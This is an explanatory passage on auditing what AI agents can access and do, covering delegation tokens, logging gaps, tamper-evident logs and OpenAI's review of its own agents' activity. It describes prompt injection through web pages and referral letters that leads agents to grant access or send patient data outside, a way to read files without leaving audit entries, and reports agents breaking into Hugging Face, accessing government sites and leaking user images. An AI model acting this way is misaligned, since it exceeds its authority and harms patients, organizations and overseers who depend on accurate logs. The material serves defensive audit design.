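Managers have understandable reasons to approve permissions. *To authorize or not authorize* (2014), an interview study, found that reviews were large, technical and frequent, which made mistakes likely. A manager may not know what a permission with a cryptic name allows, and removing it might stop an employee from working. One specialist told Baumer and colleagues about an organization that required a written note with each decision, where one reviewer entered question marks every time. Staff at the Norwegian hospitals could similarly type any character as a reason for opening a chart.

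Baumer and colleagues also tested whether changing the default answer would help. They asked 102 participants from a university to review 160 permissions in an invented marketing department. Half of the permissions were excessive. They also provided a page of instructions with enough information to judge each one. The software preselected "accept" for one group, "reject" for another and nothing for the third.

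| Preselected answer | Average time | Permissions kept | Share of kept permissions that were excessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 57.8% | 21.0% |
| Accept | 19 minutes | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| Reject | 21 minutes | 51.8% | 22.9% |

Preselecting "reject" led people to revoke more permissions, but they also revoked more that employees needed, and the remaining list was no more accurate. The group without a preselected answer removed roughly three-quarters of the excess permissions, taking about ten seconds per decision. Real managers do much worse, probably in part because they don't have a page explaining which permissions each employee needs.

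Under GitLab's *Access Review Procedure*, the company removes an employee's access to a system if the employee's manager and the system's owner cannot agree within seven days that the employee needs it. The employee can then apply again.

An auditor should therefore give more weight to revocations than to approvals. Kern notes that reviewers tend to approve when in doubt, so a revocation is good evidence that a permission was excessive, while an approval is much weaker evidence that anyone intended the permission. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of software changes at a financial technology startup, found that the records showed who had approved a change and when, but gave only weak signs of how carefully anyone had reviewed it.

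Logs of past role changes can help reviewers decide what to check. Kern and colleagues used the pharmaceutical technology company's change logs to learn which roles people usually gained or lost when they changed jobs. They found 1,157 cases in which someone held a role that did not fit the pattern. Company experts checked some of these cases and found likely excess permissions, but did not have time to establish how many of the total were wrong.

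### When an agent's permissions grow during a task

Yearly reviews and nightly snapshots assume that permissions change slowly. An agent's effective permission can change several times in one task, sometimes without any change to its own account. Suppose the agent writing discharge letters starts work at 09:00:

| Time | What happens | What the agent can now do | Where an auditor could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
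| 09:00 | The task begins | Read 40,000 charts | Permission settings |
| 09:04 | It finds a scheduling tool on the hospital's network | Move appointments | The list of tools the agent received |
| 09:11 | It reads a note that contains a password for the X-ray archive | Open X-rays | The text of the note, as the agent received it |
| 09:20 | It clicks "approve" on a web page that asks for access | Let an outside program read its files | The web service's record of the approval |

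Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. An institution that lets an agent search for tools cannot list in advance everything the agent might be able to do.

The agent's getting the password is the hardest change to reconstruct. Its account has the same permissions at 09:12 as at 09:10, so a snapshot would show no difference. If the agent uses the password, the archive's log will contain the name of the password's owner. An auditor can discover that the agent had the password only if the hospital kept the data that earlier tool calls returned. Such data can also widen access in less obvious ways, such as through a private link that opens a document for anyone who has it.

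*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested agents that operate a browser and found that text on a web page could lead them to grant access their task had never mentioned. On one set of pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the unauthorized approval in all ten attempts, and gpt-5.4 did so in four of ten. In a further test with Claude Haiku 4.5, adding a request to review the details before approving made no difference, but a gate that checked requests against the access declared for the task stopped all 30 attacks and let every authorized approval through. These were small tests of a few models, but they suggest that a consent page designed for people is a poor safeguard when an agent uses it.

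In access matrix terms, the agent is running commands that add rights to its own row. A hospital can make *E* much easier to work out by preventing this. It can fix the list of tools before the task starts, block approvals of new access, and let the agent connect only to the systems it needs, so that the agent can't use a password it finds for any other system. The permissions at 09:00 are then an upper limit for the whole task, and an auditor has to work them out only once. If the hospital lets the agent gain access during the task, the auditor needs to know what the agent could reach just before each tool call.

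## Whose action it was when an agent acts for a person

An auditor may know exactly what an account could reach and still not know who was behind a request. Suppose a hospital's log shows that an account moved a patient's appointment while an AI agent was working for a nurse. The nurse may have moved the appointment, asked the agent to move it, or asked for something else that the agent misunderstood. How well the log can distinguish these cases depends mainly on whose credential the agent used.

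### The nurse's login, a shared account or the agent's own identity

In this example, 300 nurses on ten wards can use a scheduling agent, and one of them, nurse-417, asks it to find a patient a later appointment. The hospital could have set up the agent's access in any of three ways:

| Arrangement | Name in the log | What the agent can reach | What the log leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the nurse's login | nurse-417 | Everything the nurse can reach | That an agent was involved |
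| The agent has one account for all nurses | scheduling-agent | Everything any of the 300 nurses might need | Which nurse asked |
| The agent has its own identity and proof that the nurse delegated to it | scheduling-agent, for nurse-417 | What the nurse delegated | What the nurse asked for |

Using the nurse's login is the easiest option to set up. An agent on the nurse's computer can run under the nurse's account, so nobody has to create a new account or change the appointments system. According to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, people have quickly fallen into the habit of giving agents their personal and work credentials. One reader commented that such shortcuts were the fastest way to get an agent working "on a Friday afternoon". Using the nurse's login also has a security benefit, because the appointments system applies the nurse's permissions to the agent, which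 can't open anything that the nurse couldn't.

To an auditor, though, the nurse and the agent appear as one principal. A nurse could look up a neighbour and blame the agent, but would also have trouble proving that the agent had opened a wrong chart. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, which means having evidence strong enough that people cannot credibly deny what they did. It considers the loss especially serious for financial transactions and for sharing health information.

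A single account for the agent removes this confusion, because staff never use it. The hospital can also review, monitor and suspend one account instead of 300. It suits work that no particular employee requested, such as sending reminders every night. But it needs enough permissions for everyone who uses the agent, just as the shared account at the bank needed enough for all six programs. The log also shows the same name whichever nurse made the request. The agent's software could record the nurse's name, but the appointments system would have no record of its own to check it against.

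In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a purchasing department where a team tries to save time by giving a new purchasing agent an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors discover that the agent has placed orders outside company policy and changed suppliers' bank details. No named person is responsible for the agent, and investigators have to piece events together from chats, fragments of prompts and tool logs.

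Under the third arrangement, the agent has its own identity and presents proof that nurse-417 delegated the task. The hospital can limit the agent to part of what the nurse can do. NIST favours this approach, and a framework presented by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab also aims to let people restrict their agents while keeping clear chains of accountability.

The main drawback is the work of making every system that receives the agent's requests able to interpret and save the proof. An old appointments system that accepts only a user name and password can do neither. The proof also carries information about staff to more systems. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying an agent reveals about the person behind it.

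### How token exchange records a delegation

An existing internet standard, RFC 8693, can supply the proof. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how a program can trade one token for another at an authorization server, the system that issues tokens. The program sends a subject token, which represents the party it is acting for, and can add an actor token, which represents the party that will do the acting. At the hospital, an exchange could work like this:

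1. The nurse logs in, and the authorization server issues a token for nurse-417.
2. The scheduling agent sends the server the nurse's token as the subject token and its own as the actor token.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this nurse. The nurse's token can include a field called "may_act", which identifies an approved agent.
4. The server issues a new token that names the nurse as the subject and the scheduling agent as the actor.
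5. The scheduling agent passes this token to a lookup agent, a sub-agent that searches for free appointments. The lookup agent exchanges it in the same way, adding its own actor token.

The lookup agent's token might then contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.hospital.example",
  "aud": "https://appointments.hospital.example",
  "exp": 1796134500,
  "scope": "appointments.read",
  "sub": "nurse-417",
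  "act": {
    "sub": "lookup-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "scheduling-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first four fields give the server that issued the token, the system it is for, its expiry time (in seconds since the start of 1970) and what it permits. The top-level "sub" field identifies the nurse as the subject. The outer "act" field identifies the lookup agent as the current actor, and the "act" field nested inside it identifies the previous actor. Each further handoff would add a layer, with the earliest actor innermost.

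The same protocol can also hide the agent. If the scheduling agent sends the nurse's token without an actor token, the authorization server can issue a token that names only the nurse. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the appointments system cannot tell the agent from the nurse. Even if the agent sends both tokens, the server's policy determines whether the new token names the agent. A hospital can therefore adopt token exchange and still get the same log it would have if the agent had logged in with the nurse's password. The authorization server's own log might show which agent requested the token, but only if the server required the agent to identify itself, which the standard leaves to each institution.

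A token also shows only whom the server issued it to, and someone else may have used it. Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. If a thief used a copy of the lookup agent's token, the log would show the lookup agent acting for the nurse. NIST points to DPoP as protection against many such thefts. This protocol makes the sender prove that it holds a matching secret key.

### Why the earlier names carry little weight

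When the appointments system decides whether to allow a request, the standard requires it to consider only the top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". In the sample token, the system may consider the nurse, the scope and the lookup agent, but must ignore the scheduling agent.

The rule keeps access decisions simple, since the appointments system doesn't need a policy for every program that might have handled a request earlier. But it can let an agent get around a restriction. Suppose the hospital has barred the scheduling agent from the psychiatric clinic's appointments but allows the lookup agent to read them because other staff use it to do so. The scheduling agent could have the lookup agent search the clinic's calendar, and the appointments system would have to ignore the scheduling agent's name, even though it is in the token.

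The authorization server is better placed to prevent this. When the lookup agent submits the scheduling agent's token for exchange, the scheduling agent is still the current actor in that token. The server can therefore check each handoff as it happens and refuse to issue a token that would give the scheduling agent access to the clinic through another agent.

The rule makes the earlier names weaker evidence for an auditor. If the hospital's server left the scheduling agent out of the token by mistake, every request would still succeed and nobody would have a reason to notice. Servers typically sign tokens, so the lookup agent could not have changed the names without invalidating the signature, but the signature doesn't show that the server recorded every handoff.

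The nested fields identify only the actors. Jones and colleagues exclude details such as expiry times from them because those apply to the token as a whole. The auditor can see that the scheduling agent came before the lookup agent, but not when it handed over the task or whether it had broader permissions. To find out, the auditor needs the authorization server's record of each exchange.

An exchange doesn't permanently link the old token to the new one either. If the hospital dismisses the nurse at 14:05 and cancels the nurse's token, the lookup agent's token may keep working until it expires at 14:15, unless the hospital has built a way to cancel both. The log would then show an agent acting for someone who no longer worked there. Short expiry times limit this problem, but an auditor should still check whether each request came before the nurse's authority ended.

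### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem, which can arise when a broker passes on an agent's requests, takes its name from a 1988 paper by the computer scientist Norm Hardy. Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. That user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing data.

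The computer had checked whether the compiler could write to the billing file, when it should have checked whether the user could. The compiler held some authority from the company and some from the user, and it had no way to specify which it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants access to it. A user without access to the billing file would have had no such reference to pass to the compiler.

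A shared agent account recreates Hardy's situation. If a nurse on one ward asks the scheduling agent about a patient on another, the appointments system checks the agent's permissions, which cover all ten wards. The agent might then give the nurse information that the system would have refused to show the nurse directly. If the token identifies the nurse, the system can check the nurse's permissions as well.

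A document can also misdirect an agent even when nobody at the hospital is dishonest. Language models receive instructions and data together as text, so an agent may treat a sentence in a referral letter as though the nurse had written it. Surapani and colleagues describe this as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority. They point out that outsiders can put text in places an agent has permission to read, such as a mailbox.

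Suppose a hidden instruction in a referral letter leads the scheduling agent to send a patient's appointment list to someone outside the hospital. The log shows that the agent sent the message for nurse-417, under a valid delegation and with permission to send messages. The log is accurate, but the nurse never wanted the message sent. The hackers at Bangladesh Bank had to take over employees' accounts, which can leave traces such as a login from an unusual computer, whereas here every account remains under its rightful owner's control.

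Surapani and colleagues therefore distinguish a record of authority, which runs from the nurse to the scheduling agent to the lookup agent, from a record of information, including which letters, web pages and tool results the agent read. They argue that a system should check both before allowing a tool call, because the call may be within the nurse's authority but prompted by text that was not authorized to direct the agent. An auditor with only the first record will see an authorized message, and needs the second to find the letter that the agent read just before sending it.

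Narrow delegation limits the damage even if the hospital cannot detect the instruction. An agent whose token permits only reading appointments could not have sent the message with that token, and its refused attempt would have warned the hospital. Asking the nurse to approve every step is less reliable because, as NIST warns, people who get too many requests start to click "allow" automatically.

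Agents can also ask people for information during a task, including passwords. If the nurse types in a password, the agent can impersonate the nurse again, whatever identity the hospital gave it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, warns against using its request feature to ask for sensitive information.

### What NIST asked and what has followed

In a February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues, NIST asked how to handle delegation when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone, how the agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to link its identity to a person's when a human must approve something. NIST also asked how to make agents' logs of their actions and intent verifiable and tamper-proof, and how to tie each action to a person's authorization so that nobody can later deny it.

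An agent may also combine data into an answer that reveals more than its user is allowed to know. A nurse may have permission to see a patient's appointment times and list of clinics, but combined with a prescription, these might reveal a diagnosis that the nurse has no permission to see. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge how sensitive such an answer is and whether the user may have it. The proposed project would also track where prompts and data came from, which could help an auditor find a misleading letter.

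The paper leaves out both agents from untrusted outside sources and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to a model's prompt. A hospital tool that only finds and summarizes old notes might therefore fall outside the project, although an auditor would still need to know who had asked for the notes. The paper suggests uses in everyday office work, security and software development, but none deals specifically with patient records, payments or custody data.

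The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November talk by one of its authors. NIST's cybersecurity center has since released a summary of the comments and opened an online hub for the project, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The center now reviews feedback continuously instead of setting deadlines. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which the concept paper had listed among the documents it would apply. In October, NIST followed its August blog post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

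The project's main product is supposed to be a practical guide based on example systems in NIST's laboratory, much like the earlier guide on banks' privileged accounts. For now, hospitals and banks have the concept paper's questions and general advice, but no tested NIST design to copy.

### Whether existing standards are enough

NIST argues that organizations should build on current identity standards, which it calls the foundation for future agent protocols. In a report from a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, Flanagan agrees that the problems are mostly old. Standards groups have worked on delegation and accountability for decades, and AI agents expose the unsolved parts faster and on a larger scale. The meeting included an exploratory session on tracing what agents do with delegated authority.

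Several extensions to current standards address parts of the problem. One, Rich Authorization Requests, can replace a broad permission such as "appointments" with the details of a single change for a single patient. Another, Transaction Tokens, is still in development and would carry information about the original request from one program to the next. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* asks NIST to direct organizations to such emerging standards. The foundation develops identity standards, so it has an interest in their adoption. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* proposes a framework that would tie each delegation to a person and an intention, which it describes as a way to combine existing methods.

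Others consider the gaps more serious, especially when a task passes through several agents. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, engineers at companies including Oracle and JPMorgan Chase, note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2026) that the standard allows nested actors but has no common rules for preserving or checking their sequence. Their draft defines six ways to do this. Some would disclose every actor and others only some of them, which protects privacy but could leave an auditor at another organization with an incomplete chain. The draft is a proposal and expires on December 17, 2026, unless renewed.

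*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that current standards have no consistent way to classify actors. The name "lookup-agent" in the sample token is clear only because someone chose it well. If the name were "svc-0093", an auditor would have to look elsewhere to find out whether it belonged to an AI agent or a scheduled program.

The sample token also has only one subject. If a nurse and a doctor had both given the scheduling agent instructions about the same appointment, the token would name just one of them. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* treats agents that act for several users as a separate case.

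Some critics want to replace more of the current approach. In a comment on NIST's August post, the company Hushmesh argues that anyone who accepts an agent's request must also trust the organization running the agent, including its staff and how it protects its keys. Each additional agent adds more of these dependencies. Hushmesh calls for a new foundation that would make them verifiable. It has spent several years developing one, so it is not a neutral party.

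Existing standards are a reasonable starting point for a hospital that runs all its own agents. The hospital controls the server that issues every token, so it can make up for the missing rules by keeping a full record of each exchange. The critics have a stronger case when a task passes from a hospital to an insurer and then to a software supplier. Each may have its own authorization server, and perhaps none of those servers has a record of the whole chain. Common rules would let an auditor at the insurer check the earlier handoffs without relying on the hospital's account.

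Even a fully verified chain would not have revealed the hidden instruction in the referral letter, because every handoff was genuine. Surapani and colleagues consider the token format a smaller problem than turning a request in ordinary language into limits that a computer can enforce. "Find her a later appointment" does not specify which records the agent may open or whom it may contact. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions have asked for records that clearly distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did. A hospital could begin by saving the nurse's exact request with the number of the token issued for it, so an auditor can compare the request with each tool call.

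## Whether the log is complete and unaltered

An auditor can compare a nurse's request with an agent's tool calls only if the log contains every call and nobody has changed the entries. Software may fail to write an entry, or somebody may edit or delete it later. Cryptography can expose edits and deletions but not calls that were never logged, so auditors need a different method to find those.

### File reads that left no trace

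When a user asks Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarize a file, the Microsoft 365 audit log normally records that Copilot opened the file for that user. In July 2025 an employee of Pistachio, a security training company, was testing software that relied on this log and noticed that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without the log recording it. Pistachio found the problem by accident, but according to its article *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a user could also cause it deliberately by asking Copilot to leave out the link to the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this method to read confidential files unnoticed.

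Microsoft rated the fault "important" and fixed it in August. It told Pistachio on August 14 that it had no plans to disclose the fault to customers. Because customers did not have to install anything, it also declined to give the fault a CVE number, which would have listed it in the public catalogue of software flaws. But the update did not fill gaps in older logs, so a hospital that used Copilot before August 18 may still have gaps in the records it keeps to comply with HIPAA. Pistachio sells security products, so it has an interest in publicizing such faults. It credits Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity with finding and reporting the same problem a year earlier.

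When Copilot reads a file, the log records an interaction with Copilot instead of the ordinary file access it records when a user opens one. Pistachio considers this correct because it lets an auditor distinguish the assistant from the person. But the evidence that somebody had read the file then seems to have depended on what Copilot's software reported.

### Logging by the system that holds the data

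An institution can log an agent's access in the agent's own software, in the system that holds the data, or in both:

| | Agent's software | System that holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Which requests it can log | Those made through the agent's normal tools | All those the system answers, whichever program sent them |
| What else it can record | The task, the user's request and what the agent had already read | The account or token, and the records the system returned |
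| How it can miss a read | The software has a fault, or the agent finds a way around it | Someone turns off logging, or the agent reads a copy elsewhere |

The system that holds the data should log every request, because the agent cannot get the data without sending one. If a thief steals the agent's password and uses it from another computer, nothing will appear in the agent's log, but the system that holds the data can still log every chart the thief opens. The agent's log remains useful for explaining why the agent made a request.

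The order in which a record system sends a chart and logs the read also matters. If it sends the chart first, a crash between the two steps leaves a read with no entry. If it writes the entry first, a crash leaves an entry for a chart that nobody received, which is much less harmful. The system also needs a rule for when it cannot write to the log. A bank can hold payments until the log works again. A hospital cannot safely block every chart, so its record system could save entries on a local disk and forward them later.

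Copies make it harder to keep a complete access log. If an AI assistant searches an index that contains the text of a hospital's documents, it may be able to answer a question without opening the originals. The index also holds patient data, so it needs its own access log.

### Comparing the two logs

In the earlier example, an agent opened 15 charts while drafting discharge letters for 12 patients. If the record system's log lists all 15 but the agent's own log lists only 12, an auditor has three charts to investigate. The agent's software may have failed to record them, the agent may have run a script that bypassed its normal tools, or somebody else may have used its credential.

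If the agent's log lists a chart that the record system's log does not, the request may have failed on the way, the agent may have read a copy of the chart, or the record system may have a fault. Both logs should record the same number for each request, because an agent may send several requests per second, too close together to match by time.

An auditor can also compare two logs to estimate how many reads are missing from both. Suppose 860 reads appear in both logs, 40 only in the agent's and 90 only in the record system's. If reads go missing from each log independently, the number missing from both is about 40 × 90 / 860, or four. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The estimate will be too low if one cause, such as a network failure, tends to remove entries from both logs at once.

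An institution can also test its logging by making test reads and checking that each one appears in the log, as the Pistachio employee did. If a fault hides 1% of reads at random, the chance that 300 test reads will all appear is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If all 300 do appear, that is fairly good evidence that the fault hides less than 1% of reads. This calculation assumes that the fault is random, but the Copilot fault depended on how the user worded the request. Testers who always typed the same plain request might never have found it, so the tests should vary the wording, the type of file and the tool.

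### Chaining the entries together

A hash chain can help show whether anyone has changed an existing log entry. A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. Changing a single character of the data gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

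In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), record *i*)

Here *H* is the hash function and *h*(0) is an agreed starting value. A short log might look like this:

| Entry | Record | Hash stored with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, agent opened chart 7 | *h*(1) = *H*(*h*(0), record 1) |
| 2 | 14:03, agent opened chart 19 | *h*(2) = *H*(*h*(1), record 2) |
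| 3 | 14:05, agent sent a letter | *h*(3) = *H*(*h*(2), record 3) |

If an administrator changes "chart 19" to "chart 9" in entry 2, an auditor who recalculates *h*(2) will get a value that differs from the stored one. If the administrator replaces *h*(2) as well, *h*(3) will no longer match. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 also causes a mismatch.

But the hash function is public, so an administrator who can edit the whole log can also recalculate every hash after the change. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for AI agents that takes about 48 microseconds to record and chain an entry. At that speed, an administrator could rebuild a chain of four million entries in a little over three minutes.

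Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If the administrator deletes entry 3, the chain of entries 1 and 2 is still intact, so they don't have to recalculate anything.

Keeping the latest hash somewhere the administrator cannot reach solves both problems. If an outside auditor already has a copy of *h*(3), the auditor can see that a log ending at entry 2 is too short, and a rebuilt chain will end in a different value. The copy protects only the entries that existed when the hospital sent it. If the hospital sends the latest hash every hour on the hour, an intruder who breaks in at 14:40 can remove everything since 14:00 without contradicting the auditor's copy. Sending the hash every minute would shorten the unprotected period from up to an hour to up to a minute.

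### Checking one entry out of four million

To check one entry against the latest hash, an auditor needs the whole chain from that entry onward, which could include millions of entries about other patients. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check the entry with much less data.

For four entries, the system first calculates a hash of each, which can be called *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then combines them in pairs:

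- *ab* = *H*(*a*, *b*)
- *cd* = *H*(*c*, *d*)
- root = *H*(*ab*, *cd*)

Suppose an auditor has a trusted copy of the root and wants to check the third entry. The hospital supplies the entry and two hashes, *d* and *ab*. The auditor hashes the entry to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *cd*, and combines *ab* with *cd*. If the result matches the root, the entry was in the log when the hospital calculated the root.

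Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. The four million weekly entries in the earlier hospital example need 22 levels, because 2²² is about 4.2 million. The proof is therefore 22 hashes, or 704 bytes with SHA-256.

A short proof is also useful to people who are allowed to see only part of a log. A prison could give a prisoner the entry for a change to the release date, with a proof that it matched a root the prison had already lodged with a court. The prisoner could then check that nobody had rewritten the entry since the court received the root, without seeing anyone else's records. The prison could still have left out a second change, because the proof shows only that an entry is in the log, not that the prisoner has received all the relevant ones.

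### What a working system catches and costs

Agent Flight Recorder combines these methods by linking entries in a chain, building a Merkle tree for every 100 entries, and chaining the roots so that a missing batch leaves a visible gap. It publishes each chained root on a public blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain, so that no single company can easily change the root. Each root is 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the entries.

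The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial entries at ten positions, including the last two, and counted how often the system noticed:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Roots also published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
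| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed one position in ten, the last, because each entry's hash is stored in the next entry and the last entry has none after it. In the final row, a company shows one history to its regulator and another to a customer. Each version is internally consistent, so an auditor has to compare them with a root hash that the company published earlier.

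The tests that produced the perfect scores evidently left out an attacker who recalculates the later hashes, since the chain alone would not have detected one. This makes the scores less impressive. Bindschaedler and colleagues also state that detecting that entries were deleted from the end of the log after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

The full system adds little time or storage. It took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. By the paper's own measurements, the system adds about 27 microseconds, although the paper describes the added time as 48. About one entry in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds, because it closed a batch and prepared the root for publication. A hospital with four million entries a week would need about one extra gigabyte of storage each week.

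Publishing the roots would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The hospital would pay about $92 a week on the first or $275,000 a week on the second. Most hospitals would not need either. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for an internal audit, and that parties who already trust the same outside service can use that service. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between organizations that have not agreed on anyone to trust. The researchers did not test these simpler arrangements against their own.

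The system stores the full content of each entry separately, in encrypted form, and puts only its hash in the chain. If the hospital loses the content, the hash proves that the entry existed but cannot restore it. When the law requires a hospital to erase personal data, the hospital can destroy the relevant encryption keys, which makes the content unreadable and leaves the chain intact. Whether this counts as erasure under European privacy law depends on the circumstances.

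### Protecting old entries from a new intruder

A machine may not always be able to send its latest hash elsewhere. In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described a property called forward integrity, which protects old entries even on a machine that an intruder has taken over. It relies on a secret key that keeps changing:

1. The auditor and the logging machine start with the same secret key, *k*(1).
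2. The machine uses the key to calculate a tag for each entry. Nobody can produce a valid tag without the key.
3. At the end of each period, such as an hour, the machine calculates the next key, *k*(*j* + 1) = *F*(*k*(*j*)), and erases the old one. *F* is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse.
4. The auditor, who still has *k*(1), can calculate every later key and check every tag.

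An intruder who breaks in at 14:30 finds the key for the current hour but cannot compute the previous hour's key from it. The intruder therefore cannot change an entry from 13:15 without making its tag invalid. The intruder could still delete that entry, so the machine must also number the entries and end each hour with a tagged count of them.

The method does not protect entries written after the break-in, because the intruder has the current key. It also does not protect the log from an administrator who copied the first key, *k*(1), while installing the system. Because administrators may be able to edit logs, someone who does not run the logging machine should create the first key and give the only other copy to the auditor.

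### The rule for brokers' records

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers the records that brokers and dealers must keep, such as trade orders and business messages. For many years, firms that kept these records electronically had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, they may instead keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The rule does not require any particular cryptography for either method.

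The audit trail must include every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. It must also allow the firm to recreate the original record, so the firm can correct a mistake but an examiner can still see it. The custody log similarly keeps the old release date beside the new one.

The audit-trail option covers creating, changing and deleting a record, but not reading it. A broker could therefore comply fully and have no evidence of which employees or agents had looked at a customer's trades. The audit trail itself also needs protection, because an administrator who can edit both the trail and the record could change a trade and remove the evidence. A firm that chooses this option would be wise to send the trail's latest hash to someone outside the firm.

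### Unaltered entries can still be wrong

None of these methods would have exposed the guard's false record of cell checks. A hash chain also would not have revealed the file reads missing from the Microsoft 365 log, because every hash would have matched.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system doesn't try to guarantee completeness. If an agent's action bypasses the software that feeds the recorder, the recorder cannot log it, and the log's numbering will show no gap. They suggest running that software on hardware that can prove to an outsider which program it is running. An auditor could then check that the institution had not switched off or modified the software, although an agent might still find another route to the data.

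An agent's own account of its work needs particular care. Suppose an agent's software logs "read 12 notes" because the language model wrote that in its final message. The model may have read 11 or 15. The log should take the number from the tool calls, and auditors can check it against the record system's entries.

### OpenAI's search through its own records

Reconstructing access long after the event can take a lot of work. In July 2026, the AI company OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It has since been searching the records of its agents' training and test runs for other unauthorized activity. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) puts the amount of data at roughly 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes.

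Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* describes how OpenAI works back through the records one month at a time. A broad search selects possible cases, three rounds of AI review narrow them down, and human investigators examine what remains. The work uses about 7,000 of Nvidia's advanced AI chips and costs more than half a million dollars a day, or over $15 million a month.

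Successive filters can discard real cases along with false alarms. If each of the three AI rounds wrongly discarded 5% of the real cases it received, and their errors were independent, about 86% of real cases would reach the investigators. If all three rounds made the same errors, 95% would. OpenAI could estimate how many real cases are lost by planting known cases in the records or by having people read a random sample of what the AI discarded.

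By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations. It sends a notice if a model bypassed an organization's security controls without authorization or affected the availability of its systems. A notice does not necessarily mean that the agents obtained private data. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also notifies organizations when it cannot establish whether they meant the information an agent reached to be public. In those cases, the records show what the agent reached but not whether the organization meant to allow it. Better logs would not have settled this, because only a website's owner can say what visitors are supposed to see.

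OpenAI's models accessed the websites of four Australian government bodies in June. According to Zahn, the review found this in mid-August, and OpenAI notified the agencies between September 10 and 24. OpenAI then apologized and named them publicly (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). By the time it was notified, an agency that deleted its web logs after 60 days would have had no June entries left to compare with OpenAI's account.

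The review was still unfinished in the autumn. On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, but it declined to say when they had posted them. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) cites two people briefed on the matter who said the company was still trying to understand the full scope of the activity. OpenAI expects to send more notices, although a month into the search it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face break-in.

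OpenAI holds the records it is searching, so outsiders can check its findings only as far as it allows. Senator Blumenthal's office, citing The New York Times, complained in a 2026 letter to the company that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, received data on only one week of the Hugging Face operation.

In another case, outside researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki for programmers. Somebody had deleted pages, but the researchers rebuilt them without OpenAI's records, using the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The day after the researchers' report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

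## What an agent's audit record has to contain

An auditor may be unable to judge an agent's work even from a complete and unaltered log, because the entries may not identify the task or who assigned it. Suppose a hospital doctor, doctor-82, asks an agent to draft a discharge letter for patient 5120. The agent makes five tool calls in under half a minute:

| Call | Time | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
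| 1 | 10:02:05 | Read the summary of the hospital stay | Allowed |
| 2 | 10:02:09 | Read the laboratory results from the stay | Allowed |
| 3 | 10:02:12 | Read the medication list | Allowed |
| 4 | 10:02:18 | Read a psychiatric note from 2019 | Refused |
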